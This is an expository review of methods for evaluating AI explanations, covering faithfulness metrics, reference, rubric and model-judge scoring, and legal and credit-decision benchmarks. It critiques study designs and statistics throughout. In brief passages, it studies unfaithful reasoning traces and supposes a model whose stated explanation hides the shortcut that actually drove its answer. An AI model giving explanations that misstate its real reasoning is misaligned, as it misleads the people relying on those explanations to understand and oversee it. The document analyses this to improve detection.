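Random scores are also a poor choice of unfaithful explanation because they are too easy to beat. A metric only has to distinguish "gorgeous" from "a". For the classifier that responds only to "movie", the hard comparison is between "movie" and "gorgeous", which random scores seldom test. The explanations treated as faithful are not reliably faithful either. Chan and colleagues drew them from six versions of attribution methods. One of these, averaged gradients, found fewer than half of the planted words in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT. Two others, LIME and single-word deletion, have a built-in advantage on word-removal metrics.

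Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair has less than a 5% chance of being the wrong way round, the estimate is off by less than 5 points. The proof doesn't address easy pairs. Free-text explanations pose a further problem because random text isn't an explanation at all.

### Editing a fact

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replace the random explanation with a sensible one that describes a different model. They call the result causal diagnosticity. One of their examples goes like this:

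1. Take a question the model can answer, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two edited versions of the model. In one, Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other, a lawyer. Both should now answer "no".
3. Write an explanation for each: she is a researcher, or she is a lawyer.
4. Give both explanations to the "researcher" model and score them with the metric. The first should score higher.
5. Repeat for many questions and count how often it does.

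Both explanations support the same answer and read equally well, so a metric can't succeed by rewarding good prose. In the main experiments, the "edit" is a new fact in the prompt that the model is told to use. The explanations are written to match the edits instead of coming from the model.

Of the four tasks, fact checking works as described above. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", and the edit changes some capitals, so that one version can rely on capitals and the other only on Paris being a city in France. The counting task asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two. The last task has 200 questions that require several steps of reasoning.

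The table shows causal diagnosticity for Qwen2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second. The first three metrics score explanations given after the answer, and the rest score chains of thought.

| Metric | What it checks | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | Whether the same input words drive answer and explanation | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
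| Simulatability | Whether another model predicts the answer better | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changes the answer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early answering | Whether cutting the text short affects the answer | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the text with dots affects the answer | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
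| Adding mistakes | Whether a wrong word affects the answer | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives rewording | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | As above, for chains of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 throughout, and only five of its eight scores were significantly above 0.5. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-step questions. Using larger models didn't consistently raise scores. Between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen, paraphrasing's score rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

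The scores near zero overstate how badly these metrics do. Simulatability and counterfactual edits can give only a few distinct values, so they usually tie, and ties count as failures here too. For the same reason, early answering's score falls from 0.75 to 0.03 on Qwen's fact checking if it records only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that metrics with continuous scores are more diagnostic. Such metrics do separate more pairs, but much of their measured advantage comes from counting ties as failures, and 0.5 is not a fair baseline for a metric that often ties.

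The low scores for filler tokens on Gemma are more worrying, because there the metric often rates the wrong explanation as more faithful. The test's design may be partly responsible. The edited fact stays in the prompt, so the model can still answer when dots replace an explanation that only repeats that fact. Replacing an explanation that contradicts the prompt might change the model's confidence more, and the metric counts a bigger change as a sign of faithfulness.

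The test is also valid only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the matching explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so CC-SHAP's 0.90 and 0.94 on analogies are hard to interpret.

They also repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights instead of the prompt, and found correlations of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores. They conclude that the editing method makes little difference. But most of the correlation comes from two metrics that score almost zero with both methods. Without them, the correlation on fact checking is about −0.37. Filler tokens, the best metric with edits in the prompt, drops from 0.82 to 0.46 with MEMIT, the lowest of the remaining six.

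*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) also tests metrics against constructed answers. According to Angdembay and colleagues, it reports AUROCs below chance for metrics that alter the reasoning. This fits their own finding that the step-removal metric ranked traces the wrong way round compared with human labels.

### From constructed cases to ordinary behaviour

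A planted word determines the label by itself, whereas ordinary evidence is often weak, redundant or spread over a whole text. Even a slightly harder planted rule changed the results. On the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word shortcut in long film reviews but only 35% of the planted words when context mattered. Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which several words matter in a particular order. Their own results are good evidence of which methods would reveal that shortcut, but much weaker evidence of which methods would explain a judgement based on a whole paragraph.

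The edited facts raise a similar doubt. A model may use a fact stated in its prompt, such as that Rihanna is a researcher, differently from one it learned in training, and the MEMIT results suggest that this difference matters. Sun argues more generally that labels from constructed tests hold only for the task and intervention that produced them.

Failure on these cases is therefore more informative than success, provided the planted word or edit did control the answer. If a metric can't recognise the right explanation when one simple fact determines the answer, we have little reason to trust it on harder cases.

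Angdembay and colleagues tested whether one kind of constructed case resembles ordinary unfaithfulness. They told seven models to write reasoning for a given answer, and trained probes to distinguish these traces from genuine solutions. The probes did better than chance for every model, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen2.5 7B. But the Llama and Qwen probes gave no reliable signal on traces that people had labelled. Traces produced by planted hints were messier, yet Llama's probe for those transferred to some of the human-labelled cases. The researchers recommend checking constructed cases against human labels before using them as a substitute for ordinary ones. That would catch a badly chosen construction only to the extent that the human labels are right, and the annotators had only the text to judge from.

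## Scoring free-text explanations with references, rubrics and model judges

Researchers know the right explanation when they plant a word or edit a fact, but most written explanations are about ordinary questions for which nobody knows the right explanation. Many benchmarks therefore score the text itself by comparing it with a person's explanation, rating it against a list of criteria, or having a language model grade it.

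A simplified version of the e-SNLI pair about the swing can illustrate all three approaches. The premise is "A child is laughing in a swing and a woman is standing behind her", and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter." The model correctly answers "neutral", and an annotator's reference explanation is "The woman may not be the child's mother."

### Overlap with a reference

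Researchers borrowed BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE from work on translation and summarisation. These metrics count the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference. A simple version uses single words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the reference)

The table applies this formula to five invented explanations of the "neutral" label.

| Explanation | Quality | Word F1 |
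|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the premise shows that these two are related. | Correct | 0.11 |
| A woman is standing behind a child. | True but uninformative | 0.13 |
| The woman may not be the child's mother. She may not be her mother. | Repetitive | 0.73 |
| The woman in the red coat may not be the child's mother. | Adds an invented detail | 0.80 |
| The woman must be the child's mother. | Supports the wrong label | 0.80 |

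The best explanation has the lowest score because the only word it shares with the reference is "the". Replacing "may not" with "must" reverses the meaning of the reference but barely lowers the score.

Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare vectors that represent words in context, so "related" could earn some credit for being close to "mother". BLEURT uses a network trained to match human ratings. Both still need a reference, which explanation researchers rarely have, as Cedro and Martens (2026) point out in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*. Even with references, automatic metrics can disagree with experts. In *Vichara* (2026), a study of Indian appeal judgments, the metrics favoured one model's explanations, while three legal experts favoured another's.

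### An empty text with good scores

Other standard measures need no reference. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Simple counts measure how varied a text's vocabulary is or how many verbs and connectives it contains.

Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately empty explanation, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." They compared it with a real narrative about why a model had classified a loan applicant as a good credit risk.

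| Measure | Real narrative | Empty text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Share of verbs | 0.104 | 0.19 |
| Share of connectives | 0.096 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.10 | 17.37 |

The empty text scores best on three of the five measures and close to the best on the other two. The five measures don't include BLEU or ROUGE, so this result doesn't show how the empty text would score on overlap with a reference.

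Cedro and Martens propose seven metrics instead. They argue that explanations should read as narratives, with a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. One metric shuffles the sentences and records how far perplexity rises, on the theory that order matters more in a story than in a list. Five others start from a rate, r. To find it, the researchers measure perplexity after one sentence, after two and so on, and fit this curve:

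perplexity after x sentences = A × rˣ + C

A low r means the text quickly becomes more predictable as context builds up. The table compares the narrative with a plain list of the same applicant's features and their importance scores.

| Metric | Formula | Narrative | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure (higher is better) | Relative rise in perplexity after shuffling | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fluency and diversity (higher is better) | (distinct two-word share)² / ln(perplexity) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
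| Progression, adjusted for diversity (lower is better) | r / (distinct two-word share)² | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted for connectives (lower is better) | r / (connective share)² | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| Adjusted for cause and effect (lower is better) | r / (causal-marker share)² | 222.57 | undefined |
| Adjusted for vocabulary (lower is better) | r / (distinct word share)² | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted for verbs (lower is better) | r / (verb share)² | 13.87 | 17.58 |

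The list has a lower r than the narrative (0.13 against 0.15), so the narrative's advantage on the last five metrics comes entirely from the word counts, the same counts that the empty text inflated. The empty text's fluency and diversity score is 0.94² / ln(17.37) = 0.31, the same as the real narrative's. If its r were also 0.15, the empty text would beat the narrative on four of the other five formulas and lose only on vocabulary.

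The main experiment compared seven methods of turning importance scores into text, on six tabular datasets. The new metrics ranked templates below language models overall, but a template with one sentence per feature had the best connectives score on four of the six datasets. Part of this overall gap arose because methods that write a single sentence were placed last on any metric that requires several.

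An explanation can get a good narrative score and still be wrong. One of the two highest-ranked methods, XAIstories, prompts GPT-4.1 with scores from SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of features. In the loan applicant's SHAP scores, the amount requested counts against approval and the applicant's age of 22 counts in favor. The XAIstories narrative instead presented the amount as a possible sign of confidence in repayment and the age as a possible concern.

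### Rubrics and overall scores

A rubric names the qualities that a good explanation should have and scores each one. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) used three criteria that later studies adopted. A reproduction study, *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), gives the original definitions, which amount to the following:

- **Coverage:** the explanation contains the important information and misses no important point that contributes to the fact check.
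- **Non-redundancy:** it contains nothing repeated, or irrelevant to the claim and the fact check.
- **Non-contradiction:** it contains nothing that contradicts the claim and the fact check.

In the 2020 study, people ranked competing explanations on each criterion and on overall quality. Other rubrics use pass/fail grades or a point scale.

Suppose a rater gives each explanation of the swing item one point per criterion, with the "neutral" label in place of the fact check. The correct explanation gets three points. The uninformative one loses a point for coverage, and the repetitive one and the one with the red coat each lose a point for redundancy. These three all get two points, although only one contains an invented detail. When the criteria are scored separately, the red coat still counts only as irrelevant, because the rubric has no criterion for invented details that contradict nothing.

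The 2020 study shows how an overall score can hide differences between systems. One system learned only to select sentences for an explanation, and the other also learned to predict whether the claim was true. The second ranked better on coverage, by 0.21 positions, and on overall quality, by 0.13. The first ranked better on non-contradiction and non-redundancy, though by only 0.04 positions on non-redundancy. But the raters hardly agreed. Their alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy, −0.1 for non-contradiction and 0.32 overall. The study treats 0.67 as the lower limit for meaningful agreement, so these small gaps are weak evidence about either system.

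Rankings also need a chance baseline. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), 12 participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two explanations came from versions of a new method, CLUE, and one from an ordinary prompt. A CLUE explanation ranked first 73% of the time for helpfulness, 76% for non-redundancy and 68% for overall quality. Random ordering would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, so the result for overall quality is no better than chance and the other two are modestly better. The paper nevertheless describes the results as a consistent preference for CLUE.

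### Three judges with different information

A model judge applies a rubric automatically. For example, *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) prompts a judge to compare an explanation with a human one in style, coherence and emphasis, look for faults such as excessive length, and score its likeness to human writing from 1 to 5. Such a judge can recognise paraphrases, but it still penalises a good explanation for differing from the reference.

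*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) evaluates natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state as it processes a source text. The paper proposes using separate judges and limiting what each one reads.

- The utility judge reads only the explanation and answers a question, such as what the source's topic is or whether the model refused a request.
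- The source-support judge reads the explanation and the source. It splits the explanation into separate claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source for the first two.
- The writing judge reads only the explanation. It quotes any unclear wording, internal conflict or unnecessary repetition.

The next table shows what competent judges should find when the source is the swing premise and the utility judge has to name the model's label.

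| Explanation | Utility | Source support | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the premise shows that these two are related. | Neutral | Supported | No defect |
| A woman is standing behind a child. | Has to guess | Supported | No defect |
| The woman may not be the child's mother. She may not be her mother. | Neutral | Supported | Repetition |
| The woman in the red coat may not be the child's mother. | Neutral | Coat unsupported | No defect |
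| The woman must be the child's mother. | Entailment, which is wrong | Unsupported | No defect |

The utility judge flags the uninformative explanation, the source-support judge flags the one with the unsupported mention of the coat, and the writing judge flags the repetitive one. The rubric gave all three explanations the same total, but the separate scores distinguish their faults.

A vague explanation could still pass the utility test by giving away the topic. Lek and colleagues therefore pair similar sources that have different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge has to say who lent the book, once with the right explanation and once with the explanation of the other sentence:

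separation = ln(probability of the correct answer with the right explanation / its probability with the other explanation)

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the separation is ln 4, or 1.39. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores 0. Most of the measured separation came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge, rather than from the right one helping. The formula makes this likely because a judge with no explanation is at 50%, so the right explanation can add at most ln 2, or 0.69, while the penalty for a misleading one has no upper limit.

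For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the utility judge answered 79 to 86% of classification questions correctly, but the source-support judge found 76 to 93% of the assessed claims unsupported or contradicted. Averaging the scores could have hidden this problem. One source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names. The source-support judge flagged the names as contradicted, and the writing judge flagged them as conflicting with each other. All three judges were the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the study had no human ratings to check them against.

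### Agreement between judges and people

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, compared model judges with people on explanations of why a program failed a test. Of the six pass/fail criteria, formulas check two (readability and references to the code) and judges decide the other four. Twelve participants with a software background graded 24 explanations, three for each of eight bugs, and so did GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast. The judges' figures below are averages over the three models.

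| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief enough | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria but not on brevity, which participants also found hardest to grade. The pass rates undermine the conclusion about the first three. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time, which is better than the real judges' average on all four criteria. Grok did pass every explanation for its next steps, and it agreed with people 90.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published rates, is no higher than about 0.16 for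 any judge on any criterion.

People rating explanations in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also agreed 83.7% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.31. In the software study, the consistency figures imply that at least half of the participants passed each of the 24 explanations on the three criteria other than brevity. The study therefore did not test whether the judges could recognise an explanation that most participants considered bad on those criteria.

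The same study has better evidence that the scores are useful. When DeepSeek received three kinds of debugging information, 89.1% of its repairs passed the test with explanations from the top quarter by total score, compared with 34.1% with those from the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, 50.0% passed. However, the same model wrote, graded and used the explanations, and easier bugs may have led to both better explanations and better repairs.

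Deliberately bad explanations are a harder test of a judge. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) chose Gemma-4-31B-it as its judge based on accuracy on inference items labelled by 100 people, using only items with at least 80% agreement. The researchers then gave the model explanations that looked relevant but did not reconcile the two sentences, and it rejected almost all of them.

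*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), also from September, is a much larger study with a small human check. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of predictions from tabular data on eight qualities, each from 1 to 7, producing over 17,000 sets of ratings. One question was "How clearly is the explanation presented?" and another was how much the explanation would help the reader take the right next step.

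For the human check, 48 participants rated explanations of two models' predictions about whether one customer would leave a phone company. The main comparison covers four explanations and eight qualities, or 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation between people's ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.693, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The researchers call this strong alignment, but pooling the qualities makes it hard to interpret. In the full set of ratings, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate clarity higher than actionability, the pooled correlation will be high even if they and GPT-5.4 disagree about which explanation is best. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability. These figures are almost meaningless because each is based on only four explanations,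 and having 48 participants makes the average ratings more precise but doesn't add explanations.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues begin each prompt by assigning the judge a role: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user. On a seven-point scale, simplicity ratings averaged 1.84 points higher for the developer role than for the end user role. Some difference is desirable, because a developer will find more explanations simple. But each role is described in one or two sentences, and the end user is described as wanting "a clear, simple explanation". The study pooled its human participants' ratings, so it can't show whether real developers and end users differ by a similar amount.

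Changing the judge can affect ratings even more. The researchers repeated 9,988 of the ratings with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. For overall understandability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.673 with Claude's but only 0.183 with Mistral's, and Claude's and Mistral's ratings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.015). The paper describes the models' patterns as broadly similar, but these figures give that description limited support.

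Agreement between model judges doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of the trustworthiness of explanations had a correlation of 0.862, while Gemma3-27B's ratings had almost no relation to either. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with those from the user study. The closest were GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of coherence, with a correlation of 0.498 and a p-value of 0.10. That correlation and p-value imply only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

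### Judging faithfulness from text

A judge that reads only the text can't establish faithfulness, and neither can the annotators of reasoning traces described earlier. Suppose the model in the swing example answers "neutral" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "young", then writes "Nothing in the premise shows that these two are related." This explanation misstates why the model chose its answer, but it satisfies the rubric and passes all three of Lek and colleagues' judges because it describes the two sentences correctly and clearly.

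Lek and colleagues state that their metrics measure support in the source text, and their judge doesn't assess claims about the model's hidden computation. *XAI-Arena*, by contrast, asks its judge to rate how closely an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the researchers compared these ratings with a removal test, which deletes the most important features first and measures the change in the model's output. A judge that recognised faithfulness should give higher ratings to explanations whose removal tests produce larger changes, but the rank correlation between the two was −0.127.

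The ratings did correlate strongly, at up to 0.749, with how stable an explanation remained after small changes to the input. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may be partly because SHAP is generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The prompt also names the method behind each explanation, and differences between methods account for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, with SHAP averaging 2.23 points above LIME. GPT-5.4 could therefore be rating the methods' reputations, which could be tested by removing or swapping the names.

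## Benchmarks for law and regulated credit decisions

General criteria such as coverage and clarity could apply to almost any explanation, but explanations in law and lending have more specific requirements. A lawyer needs facts that bear on a legal right, and a US lender that refuses credit has to name the factors it actually used. In both fields, an explanation can score well on general criteria and still be useless to the people who need it.

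### Labels that confused two kinds of failed application

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated a person's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers often train classifiers to predict its decisions from the facts of a case. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had to rebuild the data before testing whether legal experts accept the evidence behind such predictions.

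In a 2019 dataset, 3,549 training cases had the label "no violation", but only 652 of these labels were right. In 2,636 of the others, the Court had ruled the application wholly or partly inadmissible, for example because the applicant had not tried the national courts first. The Court doesn't examine an inadmissible complaint on its merits, so it never decides whether a violation took place. The remaining 261 were presumably violations that a keyword search had missed. A conclusion that mentions only a financial award, for instance, implies a violation without using the word. A 2021 dataset was far more accurate, with 726 correct labels out of 762.

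Such errors affect explanations as well as accuracy. A classifier trained on the 2019 labels could learn to predict "no violation" whenever the facts suggest that the applicant skipped the national courts. An explanation highlighting those facts would be faithful to the classifier, but a lawyer would rightly reject them as evidence that the state had respected the applicant's rights.

Namazov and colleagues collected about 390,000 records from the Court's database and kept the 89,000 in English with usable metadata. With a legal expert, they wrote rules for sorting them. They left out inadmissible cases, struck-out cases, and cases where the Court found the same article both violated and not violated. This produced 15,221 violations and only 1,573 non-violations, and the experiments used about 1,573 of each.

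### Two ways to extract the evidence

The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, which reached an F1 score of 0.77. Namazov and colleagues explained its predictions with two methods. MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation) gives every token a weight λ between 0 and 1 and blends the token with a blank one:

blended token = λ × original token + (1 − λ) × blank token

It then adjusts the weights until the classifier keeps its prediction on the blended text but loses confidence when the weights are reversed. Penalties on the total weight and on isolated words favour short, connected passages.

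For each case, ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale extraction) tries seven ways of scoring words, including LIME, attention and random scores, at several passage lengths. It keeps the combination whose passage changes the classifier's output most when masked. This process doesn't learn any weights. Each passage must have at least five tokens, since a single word is unlikely to justify a legal decision.

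### Good scores for unreadable evidence

MaRC scored far above random words on both of the usual word-removal tests, rescaled here so that higher is better.

| | Random words | Attention | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's F1 on the rationale alone | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
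| Rationales that failed both of the expert's tests | not tested | not tested | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The tests in the first two rows favour both methods. MaRC optimises almost exactly what the two tests measure. ISR picks its rationale by the effect of masking it, which may be why it does well on comprehensiveness but is barely better than random on sufficiency. Attention was the best method when the researchers measured how accurately the classifier could label a case from the rationale alone. It was also the best under ROAR, which retrains the classifier after removing words. ISR beat MaRC on that test.

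For the human test, the researchers took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. A legal expert (Expert A) read the facts and marked the evidence for the violation. Expert B then saw only the words highlighted by MaRC, ISR and Expert A, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. Seven of the ten MaRC rationales and nine of the ten ISR rationales met neither criterion.

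Many of the fragments were barely intelligible. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR chose 25 fragments, such as "the city . 6 . on an", and 14 of them contain a paragraph number. Expert A usually marked whole paragraphs that described the events in order, but still marked fewer tokens than MaRC over the ten cases (3,959 against 5,183).

This is good evidence that the rationales are useless as legal reasons, but not that they are unfaithful. LEGAL-BERT may respond to dates and paragraph breaks, or it may respond to whole sentences from which the methods select only a few influential tokens. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but their results are consistent with both possibilities. Repeating the removal tests with whole paragraphs as the unit would help distinguish them.

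The exact counts rest on only ten cases and one assessor, though an earlier round supports the general finding. In that round, several experts separately judged every passage from five other cases. By majority vote, only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported a violation. The experts' chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Every case in the main test involved a violation, so the results don't cover explanations of "no violation", where the evidence may be that something did not happen.

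Three language models also repeated Expert B's task on all 30 sets of highlights. The table shows each model's Cohen's kappa with Expert B, with its 95% confidence interval, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Judge | Sufficiency | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) |

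Only one of the six intervals excludes zero, and it runs from almost no agreement to good agreement. Adding Expert B's verdicts on other cases to the prompt helped Gemma but lowered Llama's kappas. With a polished version of Expert B's comments as examples, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with Expert B. All three models are more than two years old, so current models may do better.

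### Advocates' ratings of written explanations

Lawyers have judged explanations in full sentences more favorably. *Vichara*, the February 2026 study of Indian appeals, uses a pipeline that labels each sentence of a case document by its role, such as fact, argument or ruling. The pipeline then extracts the individual decisions in the case, predicts whether the appeal succeeded, and writes an explanation with sections on the facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion.

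Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four models on a scale of 1 to 5. Clarity covers structure and readability. Linking is how well the explanation connects the facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome. Usefulness is how much it would help a legal professional understand the reasoning and apply it at work. The last column gives prediction accuracy on the larger of the study's two datasets.

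| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | F1 for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 72.1 |

The advocates agreed well, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.70. Mistral's explanations ranked second although its predictions were the least accurate. This is possible because the linking score rewards a good justification of the predicted outcome even if the prediction is wrong.

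The contrast with the European study doesn't prove that written explanations are better than highlights. The Indian documents include the deciding court's own findings, while those in the European expert test contained only the facts. The Indian pipeline extracts these findings before it writes anything, so a high rating partly reflects how accurately it summarizes what the judges wrote. The advocates' ratings also didn't measure whether the text reflects how the model reached its prediction.

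### Reasons for refusing credit

Neither court study had a rule for what an explanation must state. US credit law comes closer to having one, because a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes model wording for these notices. Its *Sample Form C-3* (2022) states that a scoring system gave points to the information in the application and that the total was too low, and it has a space for the lender's reasons.

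The CFPB's official interpretation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In April 2026 the bureau stopped using statistical evidence of unintended discrimination under the same law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues point out, however, that lenders must still send notices.

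Notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes in their records. Shanklin and colleagues use them as a test case for choosing between conflicting faithfulness measures.

### Three choices behind a faithfulness score

The table applies Shanklin and colleagues' three choices (claim, comparison and combination) to four measures of faithfulness.

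| Measure | Claim | Comparison | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on the named features | The input without them | One difference |
| Sufficiency | The named features are enough | The input with only them | One difference |
| Infidelity | The scores predict how far the output will change | Altered versions of the input | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Groups with higher total scores matter more | Inputs with random groups replaced | Correlation |

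An example from their proof shows how much these choices matter. A model uses four features and outputs 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations rank the features differently, and the two removal tests use the top two features from each explanation.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
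|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is a perfect 0. It still comes last on the other two measures. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, although removing either alone lowers it by only 2 or 1.

For notices, the framework needs a real procedure to examine. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed one at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it:

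1. Group related fields into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch raises the risk score.
4. Repeat this for every possible order, average the results for each factor, and name the factors with the highest averages.

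The averages, known as Baseline Shapley values, add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference. Shanklin and colleagues therefore interpret the notice to mean that the named factors account for the largest shares of that gap. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. The results are combined by correlating the fall in the risk score with the fraction of the named factors that were replaced.

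The reasons given for a denial can depend on the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. Suppose an applicant has a three-year credit history and uses 60% of the available credit. If people who barely qualify also have three-year histories but use 40%, credit use is the obvious reason. If the reference is instead an excellent applicant with a 20-year history, the short history might come first, even though the lender often approves people with three years. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the passing score, because the notice has to explain why this application fell short. One example in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score.

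A second problem arises when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the risk score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. Missed payments add 3 to the score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short history and high credit use add 4, but only when both are present. Whichever of these two switches second gets the full 4 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2.

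| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in the risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, correcting it would help the applicant most, but nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score 0.

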